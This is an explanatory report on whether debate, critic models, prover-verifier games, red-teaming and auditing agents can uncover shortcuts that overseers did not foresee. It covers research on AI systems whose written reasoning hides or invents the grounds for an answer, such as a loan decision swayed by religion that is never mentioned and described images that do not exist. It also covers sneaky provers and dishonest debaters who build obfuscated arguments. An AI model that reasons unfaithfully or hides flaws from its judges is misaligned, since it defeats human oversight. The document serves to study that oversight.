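# Can Adversarial Oversight Games Reveal Spurious Reasoning That the Overseer Did Not Anticipate?

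## What is spurious reasoning, and what is an adversarial oversight game?

Spurious reasoning, in artificial intelligence, means reaching an answer because of a shortcut, which is a feature of the input that goes with the right answer in the training data but is not a valid reason for it. The answer may still be correct, so a model that depends on a shortcut can look competent in testing and then fail when the feature no longer goes with the right answer. An adversarial oversight game is a procedure for checking AI systems in which at least one participant, usually another AI model, is rewarded for exposing faults in a system's output or behaviour. Most methods for finding shortcuts need somebody to name a suspected shortcut first. Such a participant might find shortcuts that nobody has named, and this report examines whether it does.

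### Shortcuts in text and in X-rays

In natural language inference, a standard task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. In MNLI, a large dataset for this task, the odds of a "contradiction" label are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present as when it is absent, according to *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), an automated search for such patterns. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) attributes the link between negation and contradiction to the way crowd workers produced the data. A model can score well by treating "never" as a sign of contradiction, but it will then mislabel a pair such as "She has lived in Oslo all her life" and "She has never lived in Paris", where the second sentence follows from the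 first.

In the best-known medical case, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks to detect pneumonia, drawing on 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia labels appeared on 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health. A rule that ignored the lungs and ranked each image by its hospital reached an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled images from these two hospitals. AUC measures how well a system ranks sick patients above healthy ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Networks could easily follow such a rule, since a network could tell which of the two hospitals an image came from more than 99.9% of the time. A network trained on images from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the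 same hospitals, but 0.815 on images from Indiana, which all came from one hospital system, so their origin could not help it detect pneumonia.

The hospital in this story is a confounder, a factor that correlates with the label but has no causal link to it. A confounder becomes a shortcut when a model relies on it. Some researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums.

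Ordinary testing does not catch the problem. Developers usually split their data at random into training and test sets, so any pattern in the training set also holds in the test set. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) illustrates this with a toy dataset in which stars always appear at the top right or bottom left of the picture and moons in the other two corners. A rule based on shape, position or the number of white pixels would pass such a test. The network trained on this dataset had learned position. Pictures with stars and moons in new places reveal this immediately, but someone must think of position before drawing them. The Indiana X-rays were a luckier case, because data from elsewhere revealed a drop in performance before anyone had to explain it. Linking the drop to the hospital took further experiments.

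### Correlation, reliance and silence

A correlation in the data, a model's reliance on that correlation, and the model's failure to mention it each require separate evidence, but people often confuse them.

A correlation in a dataset can be strong even if no model uses it. One pattern in MNLI, "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, has an odds ratio of 10.01, but neither of the two classifiers that Ravuru and Srivastava examined exploited it. Of the ten patterns they tested, one classifier relied on nine and the other on six, although both were trained on the same data.

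Showing that a model relies on a feature requires an intervention. The usual one is a counterfactual test, which changes one feature of an input, keeps the rest fixed and checks whether the decision changes. Zech and colleagues intervened on the training data instead. They assembled cohorts of 20,000 patients that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between Mount Sinai and the NIH. When the two hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the two training hospitals. When one hospital's rate was ten times the other's, the network's score at the training hospitals rose, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana, as one would expect if the network had learned to exploit the difference in rates.

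Many language models write out a chain of thought before they answer, but an overseer may not find the shortcut there, because the explanation can leave it out. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) defines an "unverbalized bias" by two conditions. The first is that a feature of the input affects the model's decisions. To test this, each input is given to the model in two versions, one that plays the feature up and one that plays it down or removes it. The number of inputs for which the model accepts only the first version must differ from the number for which it accepts only the second by more than chance would explain. The second condition is that, among the inputs where the decision flipped, the written reasoning cites the feature as a justification no more often than a set threshold, which the paper puts at 30%. "Bias" here means a systematic shift in decisions,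 whether fair or unfair.

In their loan example, Claude Sonnet 4 was given two applications with identical finances that differed in one sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one and approved the other. In its reasoning, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in the rejection and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the approval, and it mentioned religion in neither. Across 2,500 applications, the effect was small, at 3.7 percentage points in favour of minority religions. The model's reasoning cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision had flipped.

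Explanations can not only omit what led to an answer but also invent evidence for it. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, gave four leading models of 2025 the questions from six image benchmarks and withheld the images. On average the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with images. Their reasoning often described an image that did not exist and derived the answer from it, without naming the textual cues that made this accuracy possible. When the researchers told one model that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell, so a test that openly invites guessing will understate how well a model can answer without the image. *MedQA-MM* (2026), a study of medical image questions, lists cues of this sort, such as an unusually specific answer option or text visible in the image. It also cautions that a benchmark open to such cues does not prove that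 models never use the images.

### The assumption of a known suspect

Most work on detecting and repairing shortcuts assumes the confounder is already known. This is clearest in methods that use group labels, which record whether each training example has the suspect feature. Sagawa and colleagues built a dataset called Waterbirds by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds, so that waterbirds mostly appear against water and landbirds against land. Each pairing of bird and background is a group, and the smallest of the four, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. An ordinary network classified 97.3% of test images correctly overall, but 60.0% in its worst group.

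Their remedy is group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. Ordinary training looks for the model parameters θ with the lowest average loss (a measure of error) over all examples. Group DRO looks for the θ that minimises max L_g(θ), where L_g is the average loss in group g and the maximum is over all groups. Group DRO, with training stopped before the network had memorised its examples, raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 86.0%.

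The method worked for backgrounds because the researchers had used them to define the groups. If the network had relied on something else, such as the sharpness of the photograph, the maximum would have been taken over groups that do not separate sharp pictures from blurred ones, and the researchers could have missed the fault. For MNLI, they formed the groups by the presence of "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing", so they already suspected "never" before training began.

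Most methods against spurious correlation assume that group labels are available, according to *FairDropout* (2025). Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five repair methods for image classifiers, four of which need group labels for at least some images. They observe that researchers usually assume these labels exist, but that real datasets rarely have them. They also tried to produce the labels automatically by clustering heat maps of the image regions that had influenced each decision, but this worked poorly for complex features and very rare groups. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) calls unknown biases the more common problem. Some methods avoid the labels by treating the examples that a first model gets wrong as a stand-in for the rare group, which may improve accuracy but does not identify the shortcut.

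Purpose-built test sets rest on the same assumption. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that inference models were using three rules of thumb about sentence structure. One rule was that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its own words, so "The doctor was paid by the actor" would entail "The doctor paid the actor". They had reason to suspect this rule because 2,158 examples in the MNLI training data support it and 261 contradict it. Their test set, HANS, contains thousands of sentence pairs on which the three rules fail. Four models that did well on MNLI mostly scored below 10% on those pairs, where guessing would give 50%. HANS is a convincing test for these three rules, but it was not designed to find others.

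Arcuschin and colleagues note that audits for social bias also typically require predefined categories, such as gender or race, and hand-made datasets. Tools that explain a model's decisions don't obviously solve this problem either. In *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) found that the tools they tested were ineffective for users who did not know what to look for.

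### The games

The overseer is the person or institution responsible for the use of a model, such as a hospital that buys a diagnostic system, a company that releases a chatbot, or a regulator. Overseers cannot read every output, and on hard tasks they could not assess the outputs even if they read them. The games therefore leave the verdict to a judge, who may be a human or a weaker model and who decides on the overseer's behalf under the game's rules.

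In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a zero-sum contest between two models. Each model answers the same question, and the two then take turns making short statements up to a limit, after which a human judge picks the winner. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. One model proposes Alaska and the other proposes Bali. The Alaska side objects that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali side replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to weigh this objection, not compare every destination. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and his co-authors regard as an empirical question. Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues unopposed for its answer, right or wrong.

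A critic reads a question and an answer and writes down what is wrong with the answer. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes a critic trained at OpenAI to review computer code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into model-written programs, described each bug, and then rated several critiques of the altered program. A separate reward model learned to predict the ratings, and further training pushed the critic towards critiques that the reward model scored highly. The critic's reward is therefore based on human opinion of its critiques, and whoever reads them still makes the decision about the code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz) reports that OpenAI already runs a critic of this general kind on all its internal pull requests (proposed changes to its code).

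A prover-verifier game uses an opponent mainly to train the judge. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) had a "prover" model write solutions to grade-school mathematics problems in two roles. The helpful prover is rewarded most for a correct solution that convinces the verifier, a smaller model, and the sneaky prover is rewarded most for an incorrect solution that does so. The verifier learns from both provers' solutions to tell correct from incorrect, with correctness determined by the problems' known answers. Ideally, the helpful prover always produces correct solutions that the verifier accepts (completeness), and the verifier never accepts an incorrect solution from any sneaky prover (soundness). *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) separates solving from explaining. A faithful translator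 writes a convincing proof of the solver's answer, while a sneaky translator writes a convincing proof of a wrong answer and is given the true answer so that it can avoid it.

Automated red-teaming is a search for inputs that make a target model fail. An attacking model writes prompts, the target responds, and a classifier or another model scores each response against a description of failure, such as dangerous advice or a leaked password. The attacker is rewarded when the response is scored as a failure, but the target is neither rewarded nor penalized. Developers then review the successful attacks.

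In automated auditing, an investigator agent questions and tests a target model over many turns, follows up odd replies, and reports suspected faults. It often starts from a seed instruction, a short human-written brief on the scenario or behaviour to explore. A person or a judge model then scores the transcript or the report. To test how well such auditors work, researchers deliberately train a fault, called a planted behaviour, into a target and check whether the auditor finds it.

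### What an opponent might add

In the X-ray case, the designer of a test set has to think of the hospital before testing for it, but a debater trying to win can use any fault the judge will accept, including one that nobody anticipated. Irving and colleagues hope that when both sides play as well as they can, each will try to uncover details and counterarguments that the other missed. If one model's diagnosis depends on a metal token in the corner of the scan that identifies the hospital, its opponent has an incentive to point that out.

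But people set the terms on which the opponent wins, and a fault outside those terms may not count. A debate judge follows an instruction, such as to favour the side that said the most useful true thing. OpenAI's critic learned largely from bugs that contractors had thought of inserting. In red-teaming, a person describes what counts as failure, and in auditing, a person usually writes the seed instruction. The prover-verifier game rewards answers that match known solutions, so a correct answer reached through a shortcut still counts as correct. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that legibility, as they use the term, lets a reader check a solution while ignoring how the prover arrived at it.

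A correct verdict does not prove that anyone found a shortcut, either. Most experiments test whether judges accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, point out that far fewer test whether a judge who rejects a solution has found its actual flaw.

Most debates and critiques are also poorly suited to finding shortcuts, because they examine a single input and a shortcut is a pattern across many. Each of the two loan decisions, read alone, looks like a defensible judgment about a debt ratio, so a critic who sees only one has little to object to. An investigator agent that can submit the same application twice with one sentence changed has a better chance of finding the shortcut, but only if it changes the right sentence.

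## When does a discovered shortcut count as unanticipated?

At least four parties might have known about a shortcut before the search began: the experimenter who designed the test, the auditor (a person or a model) who searches for shortcuts, the judge who rules on the auditor's reports, and researchers who have published on the subject. When researchers report an "unknown" shortcut, often only one of these parties did not know about it. On a strict reading, a shortcut is unanticipated only if it was not on any list of suspected shortcuts that the experimenter, the auditor or the judge had beforehand.

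### Who did not know?

Researchers use "unknown" and "unanticipated" in different senses. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, use "unknown" for mistakes that a model makes with high confidence. The model's confidence gives no sign of these mistakes, but a designer might have expected them. Kruspe (2024), in *Towards detecting unanticipated bias in Large Language Models*, uses "unanticipated" for less obvious biases that the field has overlooked, since most work on bias in language models targets gender, race, ethnicity and language.

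*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) defines "unknown" by what the investigator knows. Sparse autoencoders are tools that split a model's internal activity into concepts that people can often name. A concept is unknown if the researcher could not have specified it as the answer to the question at hand, even if the concept itself is familiar. For example, a researcher who knows what surprise is may not know in advance that surprise in a headline predicts clicks.

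Peng and colleagues also separate tasks where concepts are inputs from tasks where they are outputs. This gives a practical check on any claim of discovery, which is whether someone supplied the feature's name to the procedure or the procedure produced it. The HANS test set fails this check because its designers started from three suspected rules. Passing the check doesn't establish that a feature was unanticipated, because the experimenter may have already suspected it without naming it in the procedure.

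### Four grades of discovery

A planted fault hidden from the auditor is the weakest example of an unanticipated shortcut. The experimenter knows the answer, which makes scoring easy but also means that somebody could think of the fault. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 faults in an image classifier, one of which made it label pictures containing a fork as cicadas. They then used nine tools to generate images that might reveal each trigger, and asked 1,000 people to pick the trigger from eight options. With images from any single tool, people picked the right trigger no more than half the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. An overseer's task is harder, because these participants only had to recognise the right answer in a list. Casper and colleagues add that planted faults tend to be unusually strong associations,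 so real ones may be harder to find.

A new instance of a category named in advance is somewhat better evidence. Suppose a bank asks an auditor to look for demographic bias in loan decisions, and the auditor reports that the model favours minority religions. Nobody had mentioned religion, but the instruction covered it. Such a finding can be valuable because the bank could not have tested every member of such a broad category. But it does not show that the auditor would have found anything outside that category.

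A known shortcut recovered without a hint is a stronger case still. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) describes an automatic search through the internal concepts of an image classifier. The search linked freight cars to graffiti and hummingbirds to bird feeders, as earlier work had done. The automated pipeline of Arcuschin and colleagues likewise recovered gender and race biases in hiring that other researchers had identified by hand on the same data. These results show that a search can find real shortcuts by itself. But when a language model proposes the shortcuts, a hint is hard to rule out, because its training data probably included text about gender bias in hiring.

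A shortcut most clearly counts as unanticipated when nobody had listed the feature as a suspect beforehand. In the same hiring task, Arcuschin and colleagues found that one model favoured candidates who could speak Spanish, although the job description did not mention languages and the earlier manual analysis had not covered them. But Kruspe lists language among the well-studied categories, and a follow-up control suggested that the effect was partly ethnic or cultural, so Spanish was arguably a new instance of an old category. Their finding that two models favoured loan applications written in a formal tone is a clearer example. Such claims would be easier to assess if experimenters recorded which features they suspected before the search.

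### From suspicion to discovery

A discovery of any grade has to go through four steps. Someone proposes the feature, someone points to it in actual inputs, the judge recognises it as a fault, and a counterfactual test confirms that the model relies on it. In the X-ray case, an opponent would have to think of the hospital as a possible cue, point to the metal token in the corner of the scan, convince the judge that the token is not a medical reason for a diagnosis, and show that covering it changes the model's output.

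A method can only discover shortcuts that it can first propose. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that their pipeline will not test a bias that their language model does not propose. Lakkaraju and colleagues make a related assumption, that the recorded features of the data can describe the model's errors. If they can't, no search will do better than picking examples at random.

A method sometimes points to a shortcut before anyone has proposed it. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* describes the use of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contributed most to a model's prediction. The maps often highlighted laterality markers (the labels that show left and right), arrows and the edges of the image. The investigators could notice the markers this way without suspecting them first. They did have some warning, because an earlier study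 had found that models could detect pneumonia from differences in the text on radiographs.

Recognizing a shortcut takes knowledge of the subject. The same maps highlighted the diaphragm and the outline of the heart, which a layperson might think are sensible places to look. Radiologists do not routinely use either to assess a patient for COVID-19, and the investigators attributed their importance to differences between the datasets, such as how patients were positioned. Adebayo and colleagues state more generally that deciding whether a signal is spurious ultimately requires domain expertise. A judge without that expertise may dismiss a correct claim that a model relies on a spurious signal.

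A judge may also accept a false shortcut, so a highlighted region needs a counterfactual test, in which somebody changes the region and checks whether the decision changes too. The edit must change only the feature being tested. Replacing a man's name with a woman's may also alter the applicant's apparent ethnicity or age, and Arcuschin and colleagues discarded 42% of their candidate concepts after a quality check on such edits. Investigators who skip the counterfactual test can also miss other problems. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of studies on saliency maps, reports that the maps can induce confirmation bias in experts, who find an apparent problem in a few examples and stop searching for others.

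### One flawed answer and a pattern across many

An ordinary error appears in a single answer. If a solution contains the line "7 × 8 = 54", a critic can quote it and the judge can check it. A shortcut is a pattern across many answers, so the critic usually has no such line to quote.

An example from Lakkaraju and colleagues shows the difference. A classifier learns to tell cats from dogs using pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour separates the two groups perfectly, so the classifier may use colour alone. If it does, it will confidently label a white dog "cat", and anyone who can see the dog can refute that answer. It will also label a white cat "cat" for the same bad reason, but an observer cannot refute that answer because it is correct.

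Their search procedure has this asymmetry built into its reward. For each image x that the model has confidently assigned to class c, the procedure can ask an oracle, such as a human labeller, for the true label. The reward is

u(x) = 1[true label ≠ c] − γ · cost(x),

where the first term is 1 if the model was wrong and 0 if it was right, cost(x) is the price of the label, and γ sets how much that price matters. A white dog earns 1 minus the cost. A white cat earns nothing and still incurs the cost, although the model used the same rule on both.

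Errors can still reveal the pattern. The procedure groups similar images, samples more heavily from groups where it has already found mistakes, and attaches a short description to each group. If many of the mistakes fall in a group whose description mentions the colour white, a person can guess the rule. But this works only if the pool contains white dogs, and test data that resemble the training data may have none.

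A critic also has trouble exposing a shortcut when the answer is right. It can attack the answer if the written reasoning is visibly bad, but that reasoning may leave the shortcut out. The critic then needs evidence from other inputs to show that the model would have given the same answer whatever the lungs looked like. It can't present that evidence if the rules confine it to one answer, and it has no reason to if they reward it only when the answer is wrong. A single mistake doesn't establish a shortcut either, since the classifier might have misread one white dog because of poor lighting.

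### The cost of not knowing in advance

Evidence from many inputs raises a statistical problem that grows with the number of suspected shortcuts. Suppose an auditor suspects that mentioning a hobby affects loan decisions. The auditor submits 1,000 applications in two versions each, one with the hobby and one without. In 910 pairs the decision stays the same. In 60 pairs the model approves only the version with the hobby, and in 30 it approves only the version without. The model therefore approves 30 more of the 1,000 applications when they mention the hobby, a difference of 3 percentage points.

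McNemar's test, which Arcuschin and colleagues use for this purpose, ignores the unchanged pairs and asks whether the flips are evenly split, as they should be if the hobby makes no difference. With b flips one way and c the other, the statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (60 − 30)² / 90 = 10.

An imbalance at least this large would arise by chance with probability p of about 0.0016. That is far below the usual threshold of 0.05, so an auditor who had suspected only hobbies from the start could report the effect.

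Now suppose the auditor had no particular suspicion and tested 50 features, including the hobby. At a threshold of 0.05, 50 harmless features would produce 2.5 false alarms on average, and if the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be 92%. The Bonferroni correction limits false alarms by dividing the threshold by the number of features tested, which gives 0.05 / 50 = 0.001. The hobby's p-value of 0.0016 no longer meets the threshold, although the model and the data are the same in both cases and only the auditor's prior knowledge differs.

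More data can make up for the longer list. If flips kept occurring at the same rates, the statistic would grow in proportion to the number of inputs, and these are the approximate numbers at which it would reach the threshold:

| Candidate features | Threshold for p | Statistic needed | Inputs per candidate | Model responses in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 3.84 | 380 | 770 |
| 50 | 0.001 | 10.83 | 1,080 | 108,000 |
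| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 16.45 | 1,650 | 3.3 million |

The stricter threshold for a list of 1,000 candidates requires only about four times as many inputs per candidate as testing a single one. Most of the work comes from running a separate test for every candidate. Arcuschin and colleagues did about a third less testing by stopping early on candidates that were clearly going to succeed or fail. An opponent that could pick one promising candidate out of 50 would save far more.

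The correction also requires a count of the candidates. An auditor who reads hundreds of transcripts and reports the one feature that stood out has considered many possibilities without listing them. If the auditor tests the feature on those same transcripts, the result will look stronger than it is. Testing it on fresh inputs avoids this, because the feature then counts as a single candidate. Arcuschin and colleagues similarly separate proposing concepts from testing them. Their language model proposes concepts after seeing 30 inputs and none of the target's responses, and the tests then use between 766 and 2,500 inputs per concept. They still apply the Bonferroni correction because they test many concepts.

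### Explanation tools and the unwarned user

Before language models could propose candidate shortcuts, tools that explain a model's decisions were the main hope for finding unknown ones. Adebayo and colleagues tested these tools in 2022 on hand X-rays sorted by bone age, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. To create a shortcut, they added an artefact to the training images of one class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a model relied on the artefact, they added it to images that the model had placed in other classes. If more than 85% of these switched to the artefact's class, they classed the model as spurious. A "normal" model had to stay below 10% for all three artefacts.

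The study examined three kinds of explanation. Feature attribution produces a heat map of the pixels that mattered most to a prediction. Concept activation measures how sensitive a prediction is to a concept, such as "wrist" or "hospital tag", which the user must define with example images. Training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced the model's performance on a given test image.

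When the researchers knew about the artefact and looked for it, the tools did reasonably well on visible ones. For the hospital tag on hand X-rays, heat maps from four methods had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to an ideal map that highlights only the tag, where 1 means identical. For blur, the similarity was 0.13 to 0.21. Concept activation also detected the tag and the stripes but did poorly on blur. The heat maps also gave false alarms. When normal models received hand X-rays with a tag, their maps had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 to the ideal map for a spurious model, even though the normal models did not rely on the tag.

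To simulate a user who does not know about the artefact, Adebayo and colleagues compared explanations from spurious and normal models on images without it. Concept activation scores for ordinary concepts, such as finger joints, did not differ significantly between the two models, so they did not reveal the problem. For the tag on hand X-rays, three of the four heat-map methods produced maps with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39 between the models, which is weak by the researchers' own rule of thumb. This shows that the maps differed, but not that a person could tell from them what was wrong.

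Their study of 200 users is better evidence on that point. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, and the researchers warned only one group about possible spurious signals. In the unwarned group, the median rating for a spurious model was 3 with any of the three explanations and 4 with none, so the explanations seem to have raised some doubt without leading users to reject the model. Even in the warned group, only users of concept activation rejected it, with a median of 2. Most users missed the fault even though it was planted, and finding a planted fault is the lowest grade of discovery.

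Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) gave a partial reply in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, where they argued that the earlier similarity measures were hard to interpret. They showed that the measure meant for unknown artefacts barely distinguished artificial heat maps of pure noise, which scored 0.996, from artificial maps designed to reveal the shortcut, which scored 0.991.

Cardozo and colleagues instead replaced the human user with a trained classifier. For each of three artefacts (a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole image), they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind, then tested whether it could tell which explanations from the remaining models came from spurious ones. Its accuracy on this test is the Explainer Divergence Score, where 0.5 is chance. On one set of simple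 shapes, scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.89 across artefacts and types of explanation. On another, heat maps scored between 0.99 and 1.00, and the other two types between 0.57 and 0.87. The classifier could identify spurious models from heat maps even when the images lacked the artefact and belonged to unrelated classes, where the researchers could see no obvious sign of it.

The explanation therefore often contains the information, even if people cannot see it. But the classifier relied on labelled examples of models with the same artefact it was looking for, and nobody has such examples for an unanticipated shortcut. It also returns only "spurious" or "clean", so an overseer who received a "spurious" verdict would still have to work out what was wrong.

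Newer methods try to name possible shortcuts. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) extract the stretches of sound that explain a classifier's decisions, have audio-language models describe them, and use another language model to pick out recurring concepts. People then decide which concepts are shortcuts.

Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, do something similar for models that rank images by how well they match a phrase. Their program captions every image in a collection, extracts the things mentioned, and compares how often each appears among the top-ranked images and in the whole collection. When they searched a collection of faces for "person", the share of images described as "Asian woman" was 18.7 percentage points higher in one model's top results than in the collection, and the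 share described as "smiling" was 12.3 points higher. Nobody had supplied either label. Of 15 such associations that they could check on a second collection of faces, 14 went in the same direction.

Parent and colleagues also tried their program on Waterbirds, the dataset in which the background correlates with the type of bird. Without any labels, it extracted "water", "ocean", "trees" and "forest". The program recovered a known shortcut without a hint, but the evidence is thin because it mainly shows that these words are common in the captions. Parent and colleagues leave it to people to judge whether an association is harmful.

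They do have an answer to the worry that the captions are biased. Let α be the chance that a caption mentions a feature that is present, and β the chance that it mentions one that is absent. If these chances are the same for the top-ranked images as for the whole collection, then on average

measured difference = (α − β) × true difference.

The measured difference will on average have the right sign as long as captions mention the feature more often when it is present than when it is absent. But the method cannot find a feature that captions never mention, as may well happen with a slight blur. In that case α and β are both zero, so the measured difference is also zero, however much the model depends on the feature.

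## What does the theory of debate promise about errors nobody foresaw?

In theory, debate lets a judge reject a false claim without suspecting beforehand where the error is. This depends on assumptions about the claim, the debaters and the judge, and most of the theoretical work since 2018 has tried to weaken those assumptions.

### A false claim has a false part

Papers on debate usually call the model that makes a claim Alice and its opponent Bob. Suppose Alice claims that there are 169 prime numbers below 1,000, when there are 168. The judge can add and can test whether a single number is prime, but cannot count all the primes. The rules require Alice to state how many primes lie in each half of the range. The true figures are 95 and 73, so to reach 169 she has to misstate at least one of them. Bob picks a half she misstated, Alice divides it again, and after about ten rounds they disagree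 about a single number. If that number is 943 and Alice claims it is prime, the judge can find that it is 23 × 41.

This example, scaled down from one by Irving and colleagues, shows why debate might expose unforeseen errors. Neither the judge nor the designers of the game had to suspect 943. But Bob had to know which half was wrong in each round, and the game rewarded him for pointing to it.

The formal version replaces the judge with a function H, which takes the question q and the debaters' statements s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and returns 1 if Alice wins and 0 if Bob does. If both play perfectly, Alice wins exactly when

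∃s₀ ∀s₁ ∃s₂ … H(q, s₀, s₁, s₂, …) = 1.

In words, Alice can open with a statement that leaves her an answer to whatever Bob replies, and so on to the end. The game is zero-sum, so whatever raises one side's chance of winning lowers the other's by the same amount. In a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. Irving and colleagues hope that both debaters will be truthful in every equilibrium, but they prove only that, with perfect play and an efficient algorithm as judge, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who checks a single model's answer can settle only problems in NP, a class that most computer scientists believe is much smaller. They present this as an analogy, since real models do not play perfectly and real judges are not algorithms.

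For the result to apply to real debates, it must be possible to divide a false claim into parts, at least one of them false, and to keep dividing a false part until it is small enough to judge. This is doubtful for conclusions that rest on many weak pieces of evidence. Bob must also be able to find the false part. Irving and colleagues suggest using the same network for both debaters so that neither outmatches the other, but a copy of Alice will have learned the same shortcuts and may find nothing to attack. They also suggest letting each debater read the other's internal activations, which might give Bob evidence of how Alice reached her answer beyond what she says.

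Training must bring the debaters close to an equilibrium, but it could cycle instead. For example, two honest debaters might forget how to point out lies, and lying would then start to win again. The judge must also accept that one refuted point defeats an argument, and must answer the last small question correctly. People may fail at this because they tend to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits what they already believe. Later experiments have measured this tendency, called belief bias.

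The outcome also depends on the question under debate. Bob cannot refute a correct diagnosis, even one based on a hospital's metal token, but if the question is whether the classifier is fit for use, he can raise the token as an objection. He can also argue about a pattern across many inputs. Suppose Bob claims that mentioning a hobby leads to 30 extra approvals per 1,000 loan applications. If Alice disputes the figure, the two can repeatedly halve the set of applications until they disagree about a single pair of applications, which the judge can check by running the model. Irving and colleagues describe this method for averages over large datasets, and note that the judge must be able to understand how the debaters specify each subset. The method only tests a claim that Bob has already made, so he must first think to ask whether hobbies affect approvals.

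### Debaters with limited computing power

To play the prime-counting game perfectly, Bob needs the true count for every range, which would take impractically long to compute for large numbers. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removes this obstacle for a narrower class of problems. In its protocols, the honest debater needs little more computation than solving the problem directly would take, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power. In the simplest protocol, Alice writes out every step of her work, Bob names one step he believes is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The number of questions humans must answer stays constant however long the work is.

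The theory treats human judgement as an oracle, which answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. Since people disagree, its answers can be random. For example, Alice reviews the research on caffeine and learning, and leaves out one study because of a clear methodological flaw. She must state how likely a human rater is to agree with her, say 75%. If Bob challenges this figure, multiple raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%. This method saves effort only if small shifts in human answers can't add up to a large shift in the result.

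Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) show in *Debate is efficient with your time* that, if the debaters have unlimited computing power, a judge can check a computation of m elementary steps by reading only log₂(m) + 3 bits of the record. For a million steps, that is about 23 bits: 20 to identify the step that Bob disputes, and three for its output and two inputs.

The 2023 protocols require Alice to be able to write out an argument that people could, in principle, check from beginning to end. A radiologist who recognises a disease from long experience may have no such argument.

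### Flaws that neither side can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a problem in debates between people about physics questions in front of human judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters knew that the conclusion was wrong, but neither knew which step contained the error. The honest debater could say only that each step had a small chance of being false. Barnes and Christiano call this kind of argument an obfuscated argument.

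They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose prime factors nobody knows. A quick test proves that it has some. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, arguing that there are none below some number X and none above it. One of these statements must be false, but a debater who could reliably tell which would be able to factor the number. Here the judge might at least notice that the dishonest side's argument depends on a problem known to be hard.

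The physics arguments contained no such warning. To build an argument of this kind, a debater picks a subclaim that sounds relevant and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats this many times. A judge who checks a few steps of the obfuscated argument will find almost all of them correct, compared with all of them in an honest argument.

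Overseers can also know that something is wrong but not what, as with the drop in performance on the Indiana X-rays.

Barnes and Christiano also argue that even an honest debater may have to give an argument that differs from the reasoning behind its belief, because that reasoning may rest on intuitions the judge cannot check. Such a difference is therefore no sign of dishonesty, and the debate may examine the stated argument without reaching the reasoning behind the belief.

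### Winning without finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) removes Bob's need to locate the error. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. Alice then chooses a subclaim to pursue and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low. Each round compares that estimate with what Bob's next set of estimates implies, except the last, which compares it with a human answer. Alice earns a reward proportional to the gap, but only if she named its direction correctly.

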